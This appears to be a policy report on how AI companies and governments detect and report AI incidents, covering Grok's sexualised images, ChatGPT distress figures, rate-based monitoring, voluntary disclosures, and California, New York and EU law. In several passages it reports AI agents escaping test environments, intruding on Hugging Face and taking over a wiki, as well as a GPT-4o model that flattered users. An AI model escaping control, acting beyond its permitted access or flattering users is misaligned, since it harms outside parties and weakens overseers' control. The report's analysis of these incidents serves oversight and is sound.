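Later estimates suggest that 6,700 was not an exaggeration. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or more than 8,000 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million, including some 23,000 that probably showed children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*,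 the group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, of which only 101 probably showed children.

Gomez and colleagues argue that for harms like these, nobody can say whether a particular harm would have happened without the AI. This is convincing for psychological harm but less so for the Grok images, because Grok plainly made each one. The difficulty with them is that a single image might be only moderately harmful on a severity scale, while millions amount to mass abuse. Thousands of users made the requests independently, but they all used the same Grok feature, so xAI, the company behind Grok, could have counted the images.

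xAI had nothing to report under SB 53, because nobody stole the model's weights and sexual images are not among the causes of catastrophe that the law recognises. EU law is more likely to cover the images. If they infringed laws that protect privacy or personal data, they could count as a fundamental-rights infringement, and they easily meet the Commission's requirement that such infringements be large-scale. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* notes that xAI had also signed the Code's safety chapter, but the extra duties apply only if Grok's model has systemic risk. AI Forensics thinks it arguably does, because of Grok's reach through X.

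The Commission instead opened an investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. X had to produce a special risk assessment of Grok's functions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. The Act applies whether or not the harm was a single event, but it didn't cover Grok's own website and apps.

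### ChatGPT users in distress

The psychological harm that some people suffer while using chatbots has no identifiable beginning, unlike the harm from Grok's images, which can be dated to the weeks when they appeared. Gomez and colleagues call this psychological harm a "standing condition" and cite a figure of about 500,000 people, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

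The original source, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), divides the numbers differently. The 0.07% covers only users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An estimated 0.15% of users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If 0.07% is 500,000 people, each of these last two groups has more than a million. The three groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

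These figures count people who show signs of distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT. In any group of several hundred million people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and many of them would be even without a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the whole number as evidence of ongoing harm. But if a chatbot makes even 1% of those 500,000 people worse, it harms 5,000 people a week, and no reporting rule requires its provider to report that number to anyone.

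A single severe case can still be reportable, since the Code's list of harms includes serious harm to mental health. But in any one case, it is usually unclear whether the model caused the harm. Across millions of users, a provider might see that crises became more common after it released a new model, even if it couldn't tell which ones the model had caused.

### Reporting a change in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which banks already use for fraud. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every week, so it reacts when losses rise above an agreed level. An AI provider would track the rate of a harm and report when it leaves an agreed range. Companies would first have to agree on categories of harm. They would then need to measure those harms continuously, instead of in the occasional snapshots they disclose now, before anyone could set sensible limits.

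Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users. Over three months, its provider finds signs of a mental health emergency in an average of 7 in every 10,000 users each week, or 70,000 people. The provider and a regulator agree that this rate can vary by 20% either way, from 5.6 to 8.4 per 10,000. The provider must report if the rate stays outside that range for two weeks in a row. At the start of week 3, the provider releases a new version of its model that flatters users more.

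| Week | Users flagged | Rate per 10,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71,000 | 7.1 | Within the range |
| 2 | 69,000 | 6.9 | Within the range |
| 3 | 86,000 | 8.6 | Outside for one week |
| 4 | 91,000 | 9.1 | Outside for two weeks, so a report is due |

The provider has to report even though it can't show that the model caused anyone's crisis. Chance is very unlikely to explain the count in week 4, which is 21,000 above average. If cases are independent, a count of 70,000 varies randomly by about its square root, or 265 people. The model, the users or the software that flags them must have changed, and the regulator can ask which. The range has a lower limit because a sudden fall may mean that the software has stopped working.

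The same limits would work less well for a small provider. With 100,000 users, it would expect to flag 70 people a week, and the count would fall outside the limits by chance roughly one week in twelve. Requiring two such weeks in a row would cut false alarms to less than one week in a hundred.

The method's main weakness is that a steady rate never triggers a report, however bad it is. The provider in the example could have 70,000 users in crisis every week for years without having to report it. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding fixed thresholds for particular harms to the limits on change, which partly solves this. A regulator could also ask providers for the rate at regular intervals.

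### Who sets the baseline?

A provider that chooses its own baseline can ensure that it rarely has to report. It could measure during an unusually bad month, or define the harm so broadly that a rise in severe cases is hidden among mild ones. It could also keep resetting the baseline. If the provider in the example reset it to the latest rate every quarter, the rate could rise by 15% a quarter and double in little more than a year without leaving the 20% range.

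An honest provider could also have to report simply because it got better at noticing people in distress. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. If a provider's software improved from catching 60% of cases to catching 80%, the measured rate would rise from 7 to 9.3 per 10,000 with no change in the users, and the provider would then have to report.

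Both problems have fairly simple remedies. A regulator could fix the baseline for a year or more and approve any change to it. When a provider updates its software, it could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and use the results to convert the baseline. Agreed definitions would let a regulator compare companies and spot any with an unusually high baseline. Gomez and colleagues also want to combine data across developers, but they expect reliable baselines to take a long time because few incidents have been recorded and most of the useful data is private.

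Outsiders can check the numbers when outputs are public. Oh counted Grok's images without xAI's help and could compare them with other sites. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around the new year to below 10% by mid-January. A regulator could have used those figures to test any baseline xAI proposed.

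Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for private conversations with ChatGPT, so the objection is much stronger there. An auditor would need access to the flagging software and a sample of the conversations, which are among the most sensitive data a company can hold. Even without an audit, rules could require a provider to file its baseline and method with the regulator in advance. The provider might still choose a generous baseline, but it couldn't quietly change it after a bad month.

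## What companies report without being required to

OpenAI voluntarily published its figures on ChatGPT users in distress. AI companies also volunteer a good deal of other safety information, mostly through the five channels below. Each company decides what to include, although those that exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed on what kinds to exchange.

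| Channel | Who receives it | Does it cover the model's own failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and misuse reports | The public | Rarely, since they describe misuse by outsiders |
| System cards | The public | Yes, but mostly failures in tests before release |
| Accounts of particular incidents | The public | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Partly, as security flaws or dangerous abilities |
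| Promises to notify governments | Governments | No, they depend on what a model can do |

### What companies tell the public

OpenAI has published the longest series of threat reports. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, lists nine published between February 2024 and February 2026. The reports identify groups that used OpenAI's models for purposes such as phishing, writing malware or interfering in elections, and give the number of accounts OpenAI banned. The index also lists three reports that Anthropic published in 2025, including the one on the hackers who used Claude Code for espionage, and one from Google. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta regularly reported on abuse of its social platforms but had published nothing similar about its most advanced AI models.

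Threat reports help other companies recognise the same attackers. But they cover people who misuse a product, and the company usually caught those people itself. An agent that escaped from its own developer's test would not normally appear in one.

A system card, the document that a company publishes with a new model, covers the model's own behaviour through results from safety tests, which can include tests for deception or hacking ability. The company chooses the tests, and most of the results date from before release, so a system card is a poor record of what goes wrong later. Meta has promised to update its equivalent, the preparedness report, if the model is involved in a major incident.

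Some companies also describe their procedures in the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire partly about incident management. The OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have submitted substantive answers, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have submitted none. The answers describe how a company says it would handle an incident rather than disclose the incidents it has had.

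Accounts of particular incidents are the most informative of these documents. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in July, August and September 2026, OpenAI explains that it first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that its models had resorted to solving hard tasks with methods OpenAI did not want. The later explanation would lead other companies to check how they train their models rather than their firewalls.

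Other AI companies disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI did, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). One company's openness may make it easier for others to come forward. But OpenAI made its first announcement after Hugging Face had already gone public. Earlier disclosures also followed problems that users could already see. In 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape its answers, after unauthorised changes had made it censor political content and, later, make racially charged statements. OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

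Companies have a strong reason to explain a failure that outsiders have already noticed. Outsiders can't easily judge how often companies disclose failures that nobody else could see, because that requires knowing about the undisclosed ones. California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers some evidence. It alleges that OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI disputes the suit's account of its transparency, and no court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, even a company that publishes long technical reports on one incident may leave many others undisclosed.

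### What companies tell each other

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them
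- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members can use the information they receive, including improving safeguards, model evaluations and incident response plans. A member can't use a rival's information to make a more competitive product. This restriction and legal protections for intellectual property and against breaches of competition law are meant to let companies be candid.

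It is hard to tell how well this works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. It doesn't list the number of items shared or the companies that contributed, so one member could have supplied nearly everything.

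None of the three categories is specifically for incidents. An attack by a member's agent on another company would not be a "threat" under the agreement, because that category covers attacks on AI models, not attacks by them. The member could still share the flaw that let the agent escape, or warn other members about its hacking ability, but the agreement doesn't oblige members to share information. A victim outside the Forum, such as Hugging Face, would not receive the warning through this channel. The Forum plans to include more AI developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

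The Forum says in its slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs, and warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties.

If a company had to file an official report whenever it warned a competitor about a jailbreak, it would probably give fewer warnings. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim (2025) make a related point about reporting to regulators: fear of fines can deter people from using a voluntary system that exists for learning. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

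The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have an interest in keeping that requirement narrow. Under the present agreement, one member can tell five competitors about a near miss without any government learning of it. A government could require a short, confidential report of a serious near miss and still promise not to punish a company for discussing it with competitors.

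### Promises to notify governments

Some companies have promised to tell a government when a model reaches a certain level of danger. In the version of its safety policy that the Future of Life Institute examined in November 2025, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its baseline, ASL-2. This commitment is fairly firm because Anthropic would have to apply those protections anyway, and could not easily do so without knowing that the model needed them. The 2026 index doesn't list this promise and instead describes Anthropic's newer procedures for legal reporting.

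Google's promise has more conditions. Google will "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities if it finds that a model has reached a "critical capability level" and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, and if sharing would make frontier AI safer. Google decides whether each condition is met. If it believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk, this policy gives it no reason to tell anyone about the capability.

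OpenAI has made no comparable promise. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. The Institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses its risk thresholds.

All these promises concern what a model *can* do, so a company could keep them without ever reporting an incident. A notice about hacking ability might lead a government to prepare for attacks months before one happened, which no report of actual harm can do. But it wouldn't tell the government that an agent had escaped human control last week. A model could also cause an incident without reaching a new capability level.

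### Did the companies have reporting procedures?

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for public frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It recorded "No information found" for all five.

The companies may still have had procedures, since the Institute relied on public documents and a company survey. OpenAI described in its survey response formal plans for handling incidents, including some specific to AI safety, with thresholds for escalating a problem and staff on call. It could also quickly withdraw a model worldwide, as it had done with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But the passages the Institute published are about containing an incident, which a company can do without telling an authority. The Chinese company Z.ai came closer to describing a reporting procedure when it told the Institute that it had a 24-hour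 protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

The findings also date from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so none of the five yet had to report incidents to California. They had less excuse in the EU, where the Article 55 reporting duty had applied since August 2025 and all but Meta had signed the Code's safety chapter. The companies may have had internal procedures for reporting to the AI Office, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

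By June 2026, when the Institute finished collecting evidence for its next index, some of this had changed.

| Company | Signed the Code of Practice? | What the Institute found on notifying authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | A procedure for reporting under SB 53 and the AI Act |
| OpenAI | Yes | "No policy" |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | A conditional aim to share information about dangerous capabilities |
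| Meta | No | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Nothing |
| Mistral | Yes | Nothing |

Anthropic made the clearest progress. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, from February 2026, describes several channels for spotting what it calls "AI Events". Staff decide whether an event is a serious incident under EU law, a critical safety incident under California law, or both. They then notify an incident commander, assemble a team of experts and report to the authorities by the legal deadline. Outsiders can see who is supposed to do each step, but not how often staff have carried out the process.

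The "No policy" entry probably makes OpenAI look worse than it is. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework required by SB 53, which must cover critical safety incidents. The survey answer may therefore describe only what OpenAI had promised beyond the law. OpenAI later reported the takeover of the German wiki to the EU, although it may not have had to. xAI and Mistral could also be reporting incidents without a published policy, though a written policy is useful evidence of what a company intends.

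### What the law adds

The table compares voluntary practice with the legal duties, using the six parts of a reporting duty.

| Part | Voluntary practice | Legal duties | Does the law add something new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that choose to | Every company in the legal category | Yes, for companies that publish little |
| Event | Mostly misuse, dangerous abilities and failures already in public view | Listed harms, some security breaches, and some deception by models | Yes |
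| Start of the deadline | No deadline | Awareness in the EU, discovery in California, reasonable belief or a determination in New York | Yes |
| Contents | Whatever the company chooses | Nine items under the Code; a date, a short description and a few other facts in California | In the EU, yes; in California, very little |
| Recipient | The public or other companies | An authority, in confidence | Mostly |
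| If no one reports | Possible bad publicity | Possible fines | Yes |

Under New York's RAISE Act, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has occurred, or after learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline by refusing to reach a final conclusion. No voluntary channel has a comparable rule, so a company can wait for its investigation, legal review or a slower news week before it publishes.

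The law's requirements for safety frameworks and documents about new models mostly codify existing practice. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers submit reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), says that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing frameworks as a good practice, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information.

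Voluntary reporting can become a legal obligation, as a dispute over OpenAI's framework shows. The framework commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and rate each risk from tier one to tier three. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times by releasing models without publishing these assessments. OpenAI had published assessments under an older internal framework, which has no loss-of-control category.

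OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the older framework remained the basis of its approach. It might have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the dispute would depend on what it had promised to make public. A missing assessment would only have been a broken promise before 2026, but under SB 53 it could now lead to a fine. This makes voluntary statements more reliable and also gives companies a reason to promise less when they next revise their frameworks.

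One disadvantage of legal reporting, compared with voluntary practice, is that the public doesn't see the reports. California can pass them to legislators and the governor, but even these copies may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). Under the statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing reports on. These precautions are sensible when a report describes an unpatched flaw, but they also mean that a researcher would learn far more from OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face intrusion than from a report to California, even if OpenAI had filed one.

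### What independent databases miss

Since official reports are secret and companies choose what to publish, outsiders have tried to compile their own records. Wei and Heim identify three main collections: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (a repository of incidents and controversies) and the AI Vulnerability Database. Each takes cases from the public, filters them and publishes the results. The US government has no centralised equivalent. The Future Society, a non-profit, wants to create one, and several research groups have supported the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

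The independent databases help show what kinds of harm occur, including harm to people no company would think to ask. They also cover products and firms outside the frontier AI laws. But Wei and Heim point out that the databases often lack the information needed to prevent a repeat, and that they get too little support from industry and governments. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. These contributors can record that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but they can't check its logs to find out why.

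The largest gap in incident databases is events inside companies. If California is right that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, a database that recorded every disclosure would have included at most about a third of them. It would also overrepresent the more open companies, because a company that disclosed no internal events would have none in the database.

This makes the totals a poor measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. A rise could come from more incidents, more journalists covering AI, or more volunteers submitting cases. The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. For example, the Grok images could be counted as one incident or several million.

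Researchers at MIT use language models to sort incidents by type of risk and severity, which makes the work much easier and lets a small team handle far more cases. They can still only classify incidents that someone has disclosed. In a pilot sample reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of agreement between human classifiers on all five classification schemes after the researchers refined its instructions. Leading models had previously done substantially worse than people at assigning the AI Act's risk levels.

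### How many reports have the authorities received?

California has not published the number of critical safety incidents reported to it. The first annual summary from the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is due to reach the legislature on 1 January 2027, so the state's register of agency reports, Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, does not list one yet. The office's web page for submitting incidents has no running total.

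*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the governor's office on 18 November, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It doesn't mention how many of these the developers reported under SB 53. The recommendations it announces include expanding incident reporting, which suggests that the state is not satisfied with what it receives now. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

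In the EU, news coverage has revealed individual cases, such as OpenAI's report about the German wiki, but not a total. The Commission reportedly had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, so even a count of reports received would probably have been too low.

California's first total may be just as hard to interpret. If it is zero, developers could have failed to report incidents that qualified, or they could have correctly decided that none of the dozens of escapes did. A state official has already taken the view that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify. To tell these explanations apart, legislators would also need to know how many incidents companies had examined and decided not to report, which SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose.

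## Whether voluntary codes drift to the lowest standard

A common worry about voluntary codes is that they start a race to the lowest standard, in which each company relaxes its own practice because others have a weaker one. The argument goes like this:

1. A company that reports an incident bears the scrutiny that follows.
2. It shares the safety benefit with its rivals, who can learn from the report without making one themselves.
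3. Under a voluntary code, each company can choose how much to report, or decline to sign.
4. So each company gains by reporting less than its rivals, and standards fall towards the weakest.

The point about scrutiny is plausible. California's complaint against OpenAI cites one of the company's own reports, and the state would have had less to quote if the company had published nothing. But as it stands, the argument explains only why companies might report little, not why they would report less over time.

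### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B each have one incident a year that outsiders would not notice unless the company reported it. Reporting an incident costs the company $4 million in scrutiny, lost customers and staff time. A report is worth $3 million to each company, because the authority uses it to find the cause and warn everyone.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
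| A reports | Each gains $2 million | A loses $1 million, B gains $3 million |
| A stays silent | A gains $3 million, B loses $1 million | Neither gains anything |

A and B are each $1 million better off staying silent, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained $2 million if both had reported, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

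The companies might do better if they deal with each other for many years. Suppose each permanently stops reporting once the other hides an incident. A company that hides one then gains $1 million this year but loses $2 million in every later year. But when B reports nothing, A can't tell whether B hid an incident or didn't have one, so A doesn't know when to retaliate.

Standards drift only if reporting costs more when few others do it. This is realistic, since a company that reports alone stands out. Suppose reporting costs companies A and B $2 million each if both do it, but costs a company $5 million if it reports alone. If both report, each gains $4 million, and neither would benefit from stopping. If B stops anyway, A would lose $2 million by continuing, so it stops too. One careless company can therefore cause the other to stop reporting, but both will continue if each can see that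 the other is reporting.

### How detection and penalties change the result

With the original payoffs, A saves $1 million by staying silent, so A will report if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds $1 million. The table applies this test to three fines from real legislation and one invented loss of customers.

| Cost of getting caught | Chance of detection that makes reporting worthwhile |
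|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53 | None, since even certain detection only cancels out the saving |
| $6 million in lost customers, with no fine | More than 17% |
| $10 million, the maximum fine in an earlier version of SB 53 | More than 10% |
| $300 million, the EU maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover | More than 0.33% |

A company caught hiding an incident in California would lose $7 million from the fine and lost customers combined, so reporting is cheaper if the chance of detection is above 14%. That chance is close to 100% for an incident outsiders have already noticed, which helps explain why companies often publish accounts of such incidents even when no law requires it. For an incident on a company's own servers, the chance may be close to zero. At 0.1%, even the EU's maximum fine would not be enough to make reporting the cheaper choice.

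Governments can also make reporting cheaper. If the cost fell from $4 million to less than $3 million, A would report even without the threat of a penalty. Confidentiality helps lower the cost, as does the statement in the Code of Practice that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

### Have companies copied the weakest rival?

Meta's refusal to sign the Code in July 2025 was an early test, because companies that feared losing ground to Meta could have refused too. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

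Most of its main rivals signed anyway. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, but that chapter is the one that covers incident reporting. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese companies were among the first signatories.

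Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines, which gave them selfish reasons to join. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta avoided the Code's deadlines by not signing, but Article 55 still requires it to report serious incidents.

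What a company does after signing a code is better evidence of its standards than the signature. Five of the six companies compared above had signed the code at least in part, but by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found a published procedure for reporting under both SB 53 and the AI Act only at Anthropic. That is a poor result for the code. Still, Anthropic published its procedure in February, when most of its rivals had nothing similar, which suggests that companies do not simply copy the weakest among them.

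Company policies on safeguards provide more direct evidence of copying. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its existing internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The clause doesn't apply to incident reports, but it follows the race argument's reasoning that a company shouldn't have to accept a burden its rivals avoid.

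Companies sometimes bear such costs anyway. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The company was under close public scrutiny at the time, so this doesn't show what it would do without that scrutiny.

There is little sign so far that companies have lowered their reporting standards to match Meta or anyone else. Their behavior better fits the first version of the example, in which most companies report little from the start.

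### When industry practice sets the standard

A code can also keep standards low by defining good practice as whatever companies already do. The Code's glossary defines a "best practice" as one that providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks, so those providers decide what counts. If they all agreed that reading the news was the best way to find incidents, a company that kept no logs could claim to follow best practice.

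SB 53 similarly requires a large frontier developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its safety framework. If the industry agrees on very few practices, the last of these adds very little to the framework.

The Code has a safeguard against this drift. Its glossary defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Signatories commit to keeping their safety frameworks at least state-of-the-art, and they recognise that appropriate measures will often have to meet that standard too. They can use a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out systemic risk. Since research moves the forefront, the standard can rise even if most companies do nothing.

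But the commitment on incident reporting requires only "appropriate" processes, and under the glossary, a company can meet that standard through best practice. The AI Office could argue that the stricter standard should apply because incident reporting is one of the measures a framework has to describe. That reading is reasonable, but a company could dispute it.

How much this matters depends on how far companies differ. A provider that kept no logs could not cite its own habits as best practice if most others accepted that logging was the best way to find incidents. But if no provider kept logs, the AI Office would have to use outside research to show that logging was the state of the art. A published procedure such as Anthropic's makes the Office's job easier because it shows what a company can do in practice.

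### How California's narrow definition spread

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably before they passed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". They include:

- limiting some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm
- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million
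- dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million

The change to the definition affected weight theft in particular. The July 2025 draft required companies to report theft or unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it could lead to safety risks, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An amendment on 5 September limited the requirement to cases that result in injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, said theft is dangerous even before anyone is hurt because a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

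The amendments made the bill much weaker on incident reporting, but they did not all favour industry. Until 5 September, a catastrophe required 100 deaths, and the final law lowered the threshold to 50 casualties.

Lobbying explains this better than a race between states, since 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it. Fear of losing business may also have contributed. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, reported that AI could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030.

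New York is a clearer case of one government following another. Its original RAISE Act required companies to report an event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if nobody had been hurt. Such events included the theft or escape of a model and a model acting without a user's request, so an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested in October that the governor might bring the bill closer to California's law, which would help answer complaints about a "patchwork" of state rules.

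The amendment of March 2026 did this, and also cut New York's maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. New York and Illinois have therefore copied the narrow definition but gone further than California on other points, such as New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's independent audits. This is better than a general lowering of standards, but it leaves the same incidents unreported in all three states.

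### Twenty jurisdictions with few binding rules

Most governments outside the United States have no strict incident-reporting rule to relax. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that matter for AI policy but have no frontier developer. For 78 of the 105 records on incident reporting, the researchers looked for a provision and found none. Across all the areas they studied, only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law.

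The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it covered, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

These figures show that standards are low, but not that they are falling, because a government that has never required incident reports has had no requirement to relax. Schwab and colleagues also found that reporting duties usually use channels built for other kinds of regulation and apply to the organisations those channels already covered. This suggests that many gaps come from reusing old laws rather than copying California.

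However, Schwab and colleagues found that these jurisdictions, like California, generally lack a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and don't require reports of near misses. But they also found that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for providers.

### Can strict rules spread instead?

A strict rule in a large market can raise standards elsewhere if companies find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere. This is often called the Brussels effect, and it happened with the EU's data-protection law. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether the AI Act will have the same effect.

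One view is that AI companies can comply market by market. A company that has rebuilt its data systems for Europe has little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for European customers. The opposing view is that signatories would follow the Code worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model for each market is expensive.

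Incident reporting falls somewhere between the two. A company can easily send a report to the AI Office and nothing to anyone else. But the logs and staff needed to find incidents cost much the same whether a company reports to one government or ten. Once a company has them, reporting to another government adds little cost, and the company will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about an incident. Strict EU rules are therefore more likely to improve how companies track incidents elsewhere than how they report them, unless other governments also require reports.

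Even rival governments can agree to work together on AI-related incidents. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling them, although Trump said the following week that he didn't want to cooperate too much.

### Why did OpenAI ask for a stricter law?

OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 is the most disputed evidence that standards might rise. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2025 and argued for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. It also wanted California to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. In August 2026, it asked the state to extend the law, chiefly by requiring companies to monitor models during development.

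Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reported the suspicion that OpenAI's request was meant to hold back competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, said the new duties would require more staff, technology and internal policies. He said OpenAI could absorb the cost but smaller developers might struggle, creating a "moat" around the established companies. OpenAI made much the same point in 2025 when it argued against state rules, warning that early-stage companies often can't afford costs that large ones can.

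The moat argument depends on who would have to comply. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies covered by SB 53: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. New duties that applied only to these five would hardly stop a start-up from competing. Kimura's concern is stronger if legislators later extend the duties to smaller companies, or if a start-up has to bear the full cost of complying just as it begins to catch up.

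There is also a more favourable explanation that doesn't require OpenAI to be selfless. In the two-company example, each company would rather have both report than neither, but doesn't want to report alone. A binding rule solves this problem, so a company in that position should ask for one. OpenAI said that its stronger safeguards had required a lot of engineering work and delayed its research. It would want its rivals to adopt similar safeguards, because they would otherwise have an advantage and because an accident at a rival could harm the whole industry.

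Kimura accepts that OpenAI could be seeking an advantage and that the protections could still be necessary, which seems right. We can't tell from the request alone which motive matters more. But the request is weak evidence of a race upwards, because OpenAI changed its position a month after a public failure, when it had a strong interest in reassuring regulators and investors. Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 is better evidence, since it came before the Hugging Face intrusion and while other large developers were opposing the bill or staying neutral.

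A better test of OpenAI's motives would be whether it kept supporting the amendments if legislators exempted small developers and raised the maximum fine. A company that mainly wanted to burden its competitors would stop supporting them. Legislators don't need to establish OpenAI's motives before acting, because a rule can be useful even if the company proposing it hopes to profit from it.

### The White House's self-regulatory accord

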